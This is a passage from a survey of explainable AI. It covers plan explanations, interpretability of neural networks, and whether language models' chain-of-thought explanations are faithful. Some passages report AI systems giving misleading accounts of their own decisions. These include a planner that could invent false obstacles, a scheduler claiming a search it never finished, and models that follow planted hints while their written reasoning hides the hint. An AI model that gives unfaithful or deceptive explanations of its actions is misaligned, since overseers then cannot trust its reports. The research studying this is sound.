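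*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how a program can assemble such answers. In its example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, but the agent can get it only when Ann is there. The shop sells good coffee. These options form a tree, with the goal at the top and single actions at the bottom.

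Suppose the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, the program moves up the tree from that action and collects six reasons:

- one goal: it wanted kitchen coffee;
- three beliefs: it had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office;
- two preferences: its own card over a colleague's, and kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

If the user asks the program why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program leaves out everything that applies equally to both cards. The remaining reasons are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. When a question names no alternative, the program combines the answers for all the alternatives the agent could have taken at that point.

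The goals and beliefs come from the structure the agent runs on, but the program infers the preferences. If shop coffee was available and the agent chose the kitchen, the program reports that the agent valued kitchen coffee more. That report would be false if the agent had picked at random among the available options.

For complicated agents, contrastive answers are much shorter than full explanations. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant once the full explanation had more than ten reasons.

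To find out whether people prefer them, Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. The participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, a second got contrastive ones and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation.

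People preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where people preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suggests that participants had not expected the robot to toss it. The contrastive answer also left out that the pancake was ready to turn. In earlier studies of goals and beliefs by Maaike Harbers, Joost Broekens and others, results also varied with the scenario, so there is little basis for a general rule about which kind of answer to give.

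Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, by half a point on a five-point scale for both systems. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. The systems in the study behaved sensibly, so lower confidence was a bad result. The study did not test faulty systems, for which lower confidence might have been a good result.

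### The fewest facts that make a plan look best

People who know different things about the world may need different explanations of the same plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turn this into a search problem. A model, in their sense, contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model but not in the person's:

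C(π, M_person) > C*(M_person)

An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, all of them true in the robot's model. It is complete if it produces a model M′ in which the plan is as good as any other:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

A minimally complete explanation uses the fewest corrections that achieve this.

Suppose a robot takes an 8-minute route through a building because rubble has blocked a 5-minute route along a corridor. A third route, by lift, would take 10 minutes, but the lift is broken. The person watching doesn't know about the rubble or the broken lift. The table shows which route looks best to her depending on which of these facts, if any, she is told.

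| What the robot tells her | Corridor | Long route | Lift | Best route in her model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 min | 8 min | 10 min | Corridor |
| The lift is broken | 5 min | 8 min | – | Corridor |
| The corridor is blocked | – | 8 min | 10 min | Long route |
| Both | – | 8 min | – | Long route |

The blocked corridor is enough to explain the route. The lift was also broken, but that makes no difference because the lift route would have been slower. If the lift route took 7 minutes, the robot would have to mention both facts.

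Trying every set of corrections soon becomes slow, since ten differences between the models allow 1,024 sets. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The share of corrections the listener needs also varies, from one or two out of ten on planetary rover problems to four or five out of five on delivery problems.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm that may fall over if it moves without first tucking its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block, and telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks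 wrong again because it has no separate step for lowering the torso. A longer explanation avoids this by also telling her at the start that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

To explain a plan that went wrong, an agent also needs to remember what it believed when it made the plan. Suppose the robot did not know about the rubble, drove two minutes down the corridor, turned back and then took the long route, arriving after 12 minutes. Telling the person that the corridor was blocked makes this trip look worse, since the robot could have taken the long route immediately and arrived in 8. The trip makes sense only if she also knows that the robot's map showed an open corridor when it set out. Comparing the two current models would not reveal that fact, which is why Langley and colleagues wanted agents to keep a memory of earlier situations.

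The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that she can plan as well as it can. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating her model from past interactions. According to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a 2018 extension finds explanations that work for a set of possible models. That paper's own approach lets people add constraints to the planning problem by asking contrastive questions. For example, she could ask why the robot did not use the corridor, and see what happens to a plan that has to use it. Even when the robot knows her model, several explanations may be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users do not value them equally.

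The method's developers then tested it on people in a mock search-and-rescue task (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, 2018). They first gave 22 people the robot's role. Each explained 12 routes by correcting a colleague's out-of-date map. Twelve participants only had to show that a route was correct and optimal, and they mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people produce minimally complete explanations when they have a reason to be brief, but not necessarily otherwise.

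In the second experiment, 27 people acted as the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. They were usually right after an explanation. They also tended to recognise when an explanation showed only that a route was possible, not that it was the best. But about a third of the time they requested an explanation even when the route was already the best on their own map, probably because checking it themselves took effort.

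A robot can avoid explanations by doing what the person expects, but this may be inefficient. In the same experiment, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while routes that already looked best to the person had a cost of 16. In the building example, the robot does not have this option because the route she expects is blocked.

The 2017 paper also warns that a planner could deceive people if its corrections did not have to be true. A robot could justify almost any detour by inventing an obstacle. The method that finds the shortest true explanation could find the shortest convincing lie just as easily, so the person depends on the robot's programmers to keep its explanations restricted to the truth.

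### Answers that cite a rule

A plan can be the cheapest available and still be wrong because it breaks a rule. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, put Langley's justified agency into practice with a simulated shopping robot. Its owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. It follows two rules, written in a logic that can express "always" (G) and "eventually" (F):

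- for each object o: G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- for each object o: F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The first rule forbids leaving the shop with anything unpaid for, and the second requires leaving with every object. The severity of a violation is the number of objects for which the rule is broken. The rule against stealing has higher priority, so leaving with more objects can never make up for stealing one.

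| What the robot could do | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one, leave the other | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one, steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind. When the user asks why it did not take everything, the program constructs a plan in which it does take everything and compares the rules broken by each plan. It replies that it could have taken everything, but only by breaking a more important rule. When questioned further, it describes the theft this would have involved.

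If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, it answers that buying the watch would have been just as good by its rules. This is an advantage over a program that infers a preference from every choice.

In an online study, 89 people rated written dialogues with the robot. They found its answers clearer than two alternatives and felt that they understood its decisions better. One alternative was a vague statement that other actions would have broken more important rules, and the other quoted the rules in barely translated logic. Trust was also significantly higher with the robot's answers than with the quoted rules, but the difference between its answers and the vague statement fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Both alternatives were weak, and the study measured whether people thought they understood the robot, not whether they could predict what it would do.

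*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies a similar idea to a program that schedules nurses. The program's policies are rules it can break, but each violation adds penalty points. Going against a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7. The program looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

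A nurse-scheduling program explains an assignment by forbidding it, looking for a new schedule and reporting which policies the new schedule breaks. When a user asks why nurse Zelda had 3 February 2024 off, the program finds that any other arrangement would break the policy of starting her days off on a Saturday.

The program can give an explanation that its search does not support. When the user asks why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February, the program gives him that shift and finds a schedule in which a colleague, Yanni, loses the day shift she prefers. The search is too large to finish, so the program stops after five seconds without finding a better schedule and uses the last one it found. It still prints that all possible schedules would violate policies, even though it has not checked them all. It adds a note that other schedules might violate different policies,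 but does not mention that one might violate none.

In a survey of 12 people, nine found each explanation clear on first reading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule, and five wanted more about Howard's. A survey this small can suggest improvements, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

Like MYCIN, neither system can justify its rules. If Howard asks why Yanni's preference should count as much as consecutive rest days, the program can give no reason beyond the number 3, which its programmers chose.

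### Agents trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards and penalties, and nobody has to write down its goals, beliefs or rules in words. The result is a policy, which selects an action in each situation. A common method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-looking actions from then on. In its simplest form, without discounting later rewards, it updates the estimate after each step:

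new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (reward + best Q in the next situation − Q(s, a))

Suppose the robot in the building learns this way, with a reward of −1 for every minute. It starts with estimates of −5 for the corridor and −8 for the long route. It tries the corridor, reaches the rubble after two minutes and needs ten more (two back and eight by the long route). With α = 0.5, the estimate for the corridor becomes −5 + 0.5 × (−2 − 10 + 5) = −8.5. The robot now prefers the long route, because −8 is higher than −8.5.

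That comparison is a faithful account of the choice, but it doesn't mention the rubble. A crowd that caused the same delay would have produced the same number. If someone now clears the corridor, the robot will still take the long route until it tries the corridor again. So "because the corridor is blocked" describes how the robot came to prefer the long route, but it is a false account of what the choice depends on now. Debrief's method of changing the present situation would not identify the rubble either, because the cause lies in the robot's training.

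The robot also has no plan to report. It has only an estimate for each possible next action, so someone who wants to know where it is heading has to run the policy forward in a simulation. With only two routes, a record of past trips would supply most of the missing information. When a neural network computes the estimates from camera images, its weights are also hard to interpret. This is why Langley left opaque policies learned from large training sets out of explainable agency.

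Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2018. They collected the reasons people gave for their moves while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. They then trained a neural network to translate the state of a game-playing agent into similar sentences. They called the result rationalization, meaning a reason a person might have given for the same behaviour. They tested the translations on partly artificial data, for which they knew the right sentences, and asked people how satisfying they found the results. People preferred the rationalizations to the simpler explanations they were compared with.

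A preference of this kind is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Lipton had raised the same doubt about a similar system in 2016. Suppose two agents wait at the kerb as a car passes, one because its policy responds to the car and the other because it always waits for two seconds at that spot. A translator that receives only the scene and the move will produce the same explanation for both, perhaps that the frog is waiting for the car to pass, which is true only of the first agent.

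The sentence could still be a justification under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, since waiting for a car is a good idea. It is not an explanation of either agent by Langley's standard, even when it is right, because it does not come from the agent's decision. It is better treated as a hypothesis about the agent, which someone can test by removing the car and seeing whether the frog still waits.

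## Reading neural networks from the inside, 2013 to 2026

Removing the car would show whether the frog's move depends on it, but we can't distinguish the two loan networks by changing their inputs, because they give the same output for every applicant. We have to look at their hidden units to see how they differ. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network through its internal parts.

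Two papers from late 2013 gave conflicting evidence on whether single hidden units were the right parts to study. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus worked backwards from active units in an image classifier to the pixels responsible, and found units in later layers that responded to recognisable things such as dogs' faces. Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the pictures that most strongly activated single units, then did the same for random mixtures of units. The pictures for a mixture had as much in common as the pictures for a single unit, so single units seemed to have no special status.

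### The neuron for cats and cars

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a close study of an image classifier called InceptionV1. They looked for the pictures that activated each neuron most, and generated others by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the activation. Many neurons responded to a clear subject, such as curves or wheels. But one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Nobody can tell from that neuron's activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

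Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), the company that develops the Claude language models, reported that some neurons they had studied matched a clear feature of the input, but that this seemed rare in large language models. They developed an explanation that *Zoom In* had suggested, called superposition. On this hypothesis, a network packs more concepts than it has neurons into overlapping patterns. The smallest case has two concepts and one unit, with no cut-off:

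h = cat − car

cat readout = max(0, h)

car readout = max(0, −h)

A picture of a cat gives h = 1 and a picture of a car gives h = −1, so later layers can recover either concept from a single number. A picture with both gives h = 0, and later layers detect neither. If cats and cars each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other, both appear in one picture in 10,000. Packing concepts together therefore causes few errors when they are rare. Larger networks can use patterns that overlap only slightly, and the number of such patterns grows much faster than the number of units. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a small network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

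*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, while superposition is one possible explanation for it. Another possible explanation is that a network has enough neurons for its concepts but stores them in patterns that do not line up with single neurons. The original loan network is an example, since the tidier one keeps income and missed payments apart without extra units.

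The number of patterns an analyst has to look for depends on which explanation is right. If the concepts merely fail to line up with the neurons, the analyst can look for as many better-chosen patterns as there are neurons. Under superposition there are more concepts than neurons, so the analyst has to look for more patterns than there are neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Two projects in 2023 measured how interpretable neurons were in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At OpenAI, Cammarata and others had GPT-4 describe each neuron in an older model, based on passages that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity using only the description, and each description was scored by how closely the predictions followed the real values. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. At Anthropic, a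 person rated the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata cites both figures in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and rejects the conclusion that most of the field drew from them.

That conclusion was that researchers should stop reading neurons and train a second network to separate the concepts. Anthropic's 2023 project used a sparse autoencoder, which works like this:

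1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. Convert x into a longer list of features, f = max(0, Wx + b).
3. Use the features to rebuild the activations, x̂ = Vf + c.
4. Train W, V, b and c by gradient descent to make the following total as small as possible: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ
5. Read the texts on which each feature is active and give it a label.

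The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The λ term penalises activity in the features, so that only a few are active at once. (Training also has to limit the size of the numbers in V, or it could escape the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging V.)

For the cat-and-car unit, an autoencoder needs two features, max(0, h) for cats and max(0, −h) for cars. It rebuilds h by subtracting the car feature from the cat feature. A picture of a cat gives feature values of 1 and 0. Values of 1.5 and 0.5 would rebuild h equally well, but if λ is 0.1 the activity penalty would be 0.2 instead of 0.1, so training favours the solution with one active feature. The penalty also makes that feature slightly too small. Lowering the cat feature from 1 to 0.95 adds an error term of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.095, so the total loss falls from 0.1 to 0.0975.

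In the one-layer model, the autoencoder turned 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and the median feature scored 12 out of 14, a very large improvement in readability. But the features describe the rebuilt activations, so anything the autoencoder fails to rebuild stays unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that researchers did not know how to judge an autoencoder's quality, but guessed that the method could still be useful.

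Rudin had made a similar objection to explaining one model with another. Unlike a model that imitates only a network's answers, a sparse autoencoder imitates its internal activity, but an analyst who reads the autoencoder's features is still studying an imitation of the network.

### Tracing a decision through the network

Labelled features do not show how a model got from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to find the chain of parts that produced a particular output. It relies on the design of current language models, which keep a running total, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds to this total. Some parts of a layer, called attention, bring in information from other tokens, and the neurons do further computation on the result. Anthropic's researchers described the following version in 2025:

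1. Train a set of features to imitate what the neurons do, so that they take the same inputs and add nearly the same amounts to the running total.
2. Run one prompt and record which features are active. Add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong, so that the final output matches the original model's exactly.
3. Hold the attention fixed at the values it had on this prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain weighted sum of earlier features' activations, so each connection contributes activation × weight.
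4. Start at the output, work backwards and keep only the features and connections that contributed most.
5. Suppress or replace some of those features in the original model and check that the output changes as the trace predicts.

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answered Austin, and the trace led from Dallas through features for Texas to that answer. To test the trace on the model itself, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They said they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

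A trace can distinguish the two loan networks. An applicant with a steady income, no large debt and some missed payments scores −0.5 in both. In the original network, income adds 2 points through h1 and takes away 1 through h2, while missed payments take away 1 point through each. In the tidier network, income adds 1 point through g1 and missed payments take away 2 through g2. Each input's total effect is the same in both networks, but only the original counts a steady income partly against the applicant.

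### The return to plain neurons

The tracing method above starts by replacing the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this is often unnecessary. They traced circuits through the original neurons, using slopes calculated backwards from the output to estimate how much each one contributed. Accounting for a behaviour took no more neurons than autoencoder features. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Because the method needs no second network, it avoids the errors that one introduces.

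Cammarata's essay went much further and argued that the best-known evidence for superposition had been misread. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share. *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

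A clever person can find something in common between almost any two things, so the V-shape explanation needs testing. If it is right, other V shapes should activate the neuron, and cats' faces drawn without a V should not. Even if it passes, someone explaining a classification would need to look at other neurons to tell whether the V belonged to a cat or a car.

Retraining InceptionV1 provides stronger evidence. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to faults in the architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a neuron represented a broader concept, such as cars of many kinds, rather than several unrelated concepts, as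 superposition would predict.

Older designs may still be hard to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, the 2012 image network from Hinton's team. AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are combinations of neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in a layer's activity as possible.

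### What the 90% figure counts

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The simple neurons in the loan network never go below zero, but those in many current language models do:

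activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The gate and up values are both weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. With a gate of 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 if up is 2 and −5.7 if up is −2. With a gate of −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the neuron usually has little effect. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the running total. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it, and these two effects can have different uses.

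Counting poles gives a better result than counting neurons would. The cat-and-car unit in the toy example is a simple case of superposition, yet it counts as perfectly clean because each of its poles responds to only one thing. Counting poles is reasonable, since an analyst can read a plus or minus sign without training another network. But the figure does not mean that 90% of neurons respond to only one thing.

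The result also depends on how much weak activity the audit includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity predicted that the next word was "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it covered only earlier words. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of poles or neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were relatively small, and Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise.

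A neuron with "one main job" can still respond to varied inputs. Cammarata describes neurons that grow offshoots during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its training history explains the combination, but a reader who saw only the finished neuron might well have called it polysemantic.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on one scale, because the 2023 score depended on how accurately a description predicted activity in an older model, while the 2026 estimate depends on whether the things that activate a pole belong together.

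### Tests of the descriptions

Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable. In November 2026 Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

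They began by testing how many neurons matter at once. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activations contribute little to ordinary predictions, but they could still matter in some cases, since an average over many tokens can hide large errors on a few. Bushnaq's criticism of autoencoders is also relevant, because a given rise in loss is a more serious setback for a model whose loss is already low.

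Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output. They grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and they tested these in several ways:

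- Detection: a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the researchers removed a neuron's real activity and replaced it with values predicted from the description, token by token, where the neuron was strongly active. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best have repaired.
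- Writing: the descriptions were good enough for composing text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from most other writing, even if the neuron responds only to Colorado's weather. The judge's flags are also less reliable when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages whether or not they activate the neuron, the judge would flag about 51 of 1,000 passages, and only one of them would activate it. The simulation test is more demanding because the predicted values must work in place of the neuron's real activations inside the model.

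A separate project at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has a single effect on the output, which is to make the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John.

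They read such outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. It does this by averaging the slopes that link that layer to the output over many positions in texts. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

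The 1% figure is a percentage of cases, not of neurons, so a neuron can have one function in one text and an unrelated function in another and still pass. The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the J-lens's averages and that a version designed to discard poor readouts recovers the steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

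### Larger models and stranger texts

Goodfire's figure for silencing neurons came from one model. Researchers writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. These are the results for dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

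| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number needed rose, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token, at one second each, would take more than three days.

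Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out a "shared expert", which its model uses on every token and the test did not touch. inneratom-ai included the shared expert and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When they ranked all the neurons together, 12% was enough. They suspect that routers make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because a router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. They had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, and the result may not apply there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

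This shows that even a small percentage of active neurons can be far too many for a person to follow. It doesn't contradict the claim that a typical neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately.

The choice of texts is another weakness. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to look inside models mainly to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove less than they seem to. It suggests testing them on gibberish, on rare tokens that make models behave oddly, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. For example, a description of the hidden units in Pomerleau's driving network based on roads with grass beside them could have been accurate on every test image and still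 have given no warning about the guardrail.

### Describing a neuron, tracing a decision, understanding a model

Much of the argument over Cammarata's essay mixes up three claims: that people can describe a neuron, trace a decision, and understand a whole model. All three are true of the loan network, but for large language models the strength of the evidence varies widely from claim to claim.

It is strongest for describing neurons. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, most neurons had one dominant role, and short descriptions predicted much of their strong activity. Shone and Dunlap used a different method and did not count how many neurons people can describe, but their results are consistent with this, since a neuron rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Researchers still have not settled what counts as success. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards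 that they use for a unit with a single meaning, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron does well on its causal role but does not fire on a coherent set of inputs.

Researchers can trace some decisions. The roughly 100 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit explain why a model wrote a plural verb instead of a singular one, which is a contrastive explanation. Keeping all of Gemma 3's predictions nearly unchanged takes far more neurons, 286,000 per token. A short trace can therefore answer a narrow question faithfully while leaving out almost everything else the model computed.

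Incomplete descriptions can also be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons chosen this way also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models.

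Critics of Cammarata's essay were mostly concerned with understanding the whole model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a person can label nearly every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together. A 2024 post on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site,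 had already raised the question of how breaking a model into understandable pieces could lead to an understanding of the whole.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for full understanding of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that by December 2026 the team had changed its priorities and was working mostly on problems that affected safety then or would in the following 18 months. One of these is that models increasingly solve problems without putting their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may leave out more of what led to an answer.

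## Language models that explain their own decisions, since 2022

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply, without any tool for tracing circuits. Such a reply is a self-explanation, a model's account in words of its own answer or action. It resembles what doctors got when they typed WHY into MYCIN, but MYCIN printed a stored record of the rules it had run. A language model generates its explanation one token at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer.

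A language model's written reasons can affect its answer only if they come before it, because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve more problems when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If a bank's model instead replies "refuse" and then mentions the applicant's debt, the debt may well have caused the refusal, but the sentence about it came too late to affect the answer.

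A model can write reasoning steps before its answer even when the answer doesn't depend on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often a model's answer depended on each step it had written. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, steps for judging sentiment and solving school mathematics were necessary less than 18% of the time. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, steps were necessary 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks.

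A low figure does not prove that a step is false. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers 12 when someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for √144, perhaps because it also remembers the fact. As with the two arsonists, removing one sufficient cause changes nothing when another remains. A high figure is also open to doubt, because deleting a step can leave text so unlike the model's own writing that this alone changes the answer.

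### Planting a cause

Researchers can be much surer of what caused a decision when they introduced the cause themselves. Suppose a model approves a loan, and a researcher then adds a line saying that a senior manager favours refusal. If the model now refuses, the added line made the difference. An explanation that mentions only the applicant's finances leaves out why the model changed its decision.

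Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

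In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether two models that reason at length before answering would acknowledge a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted only the cases where the model switched to that answer, and used a language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

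| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

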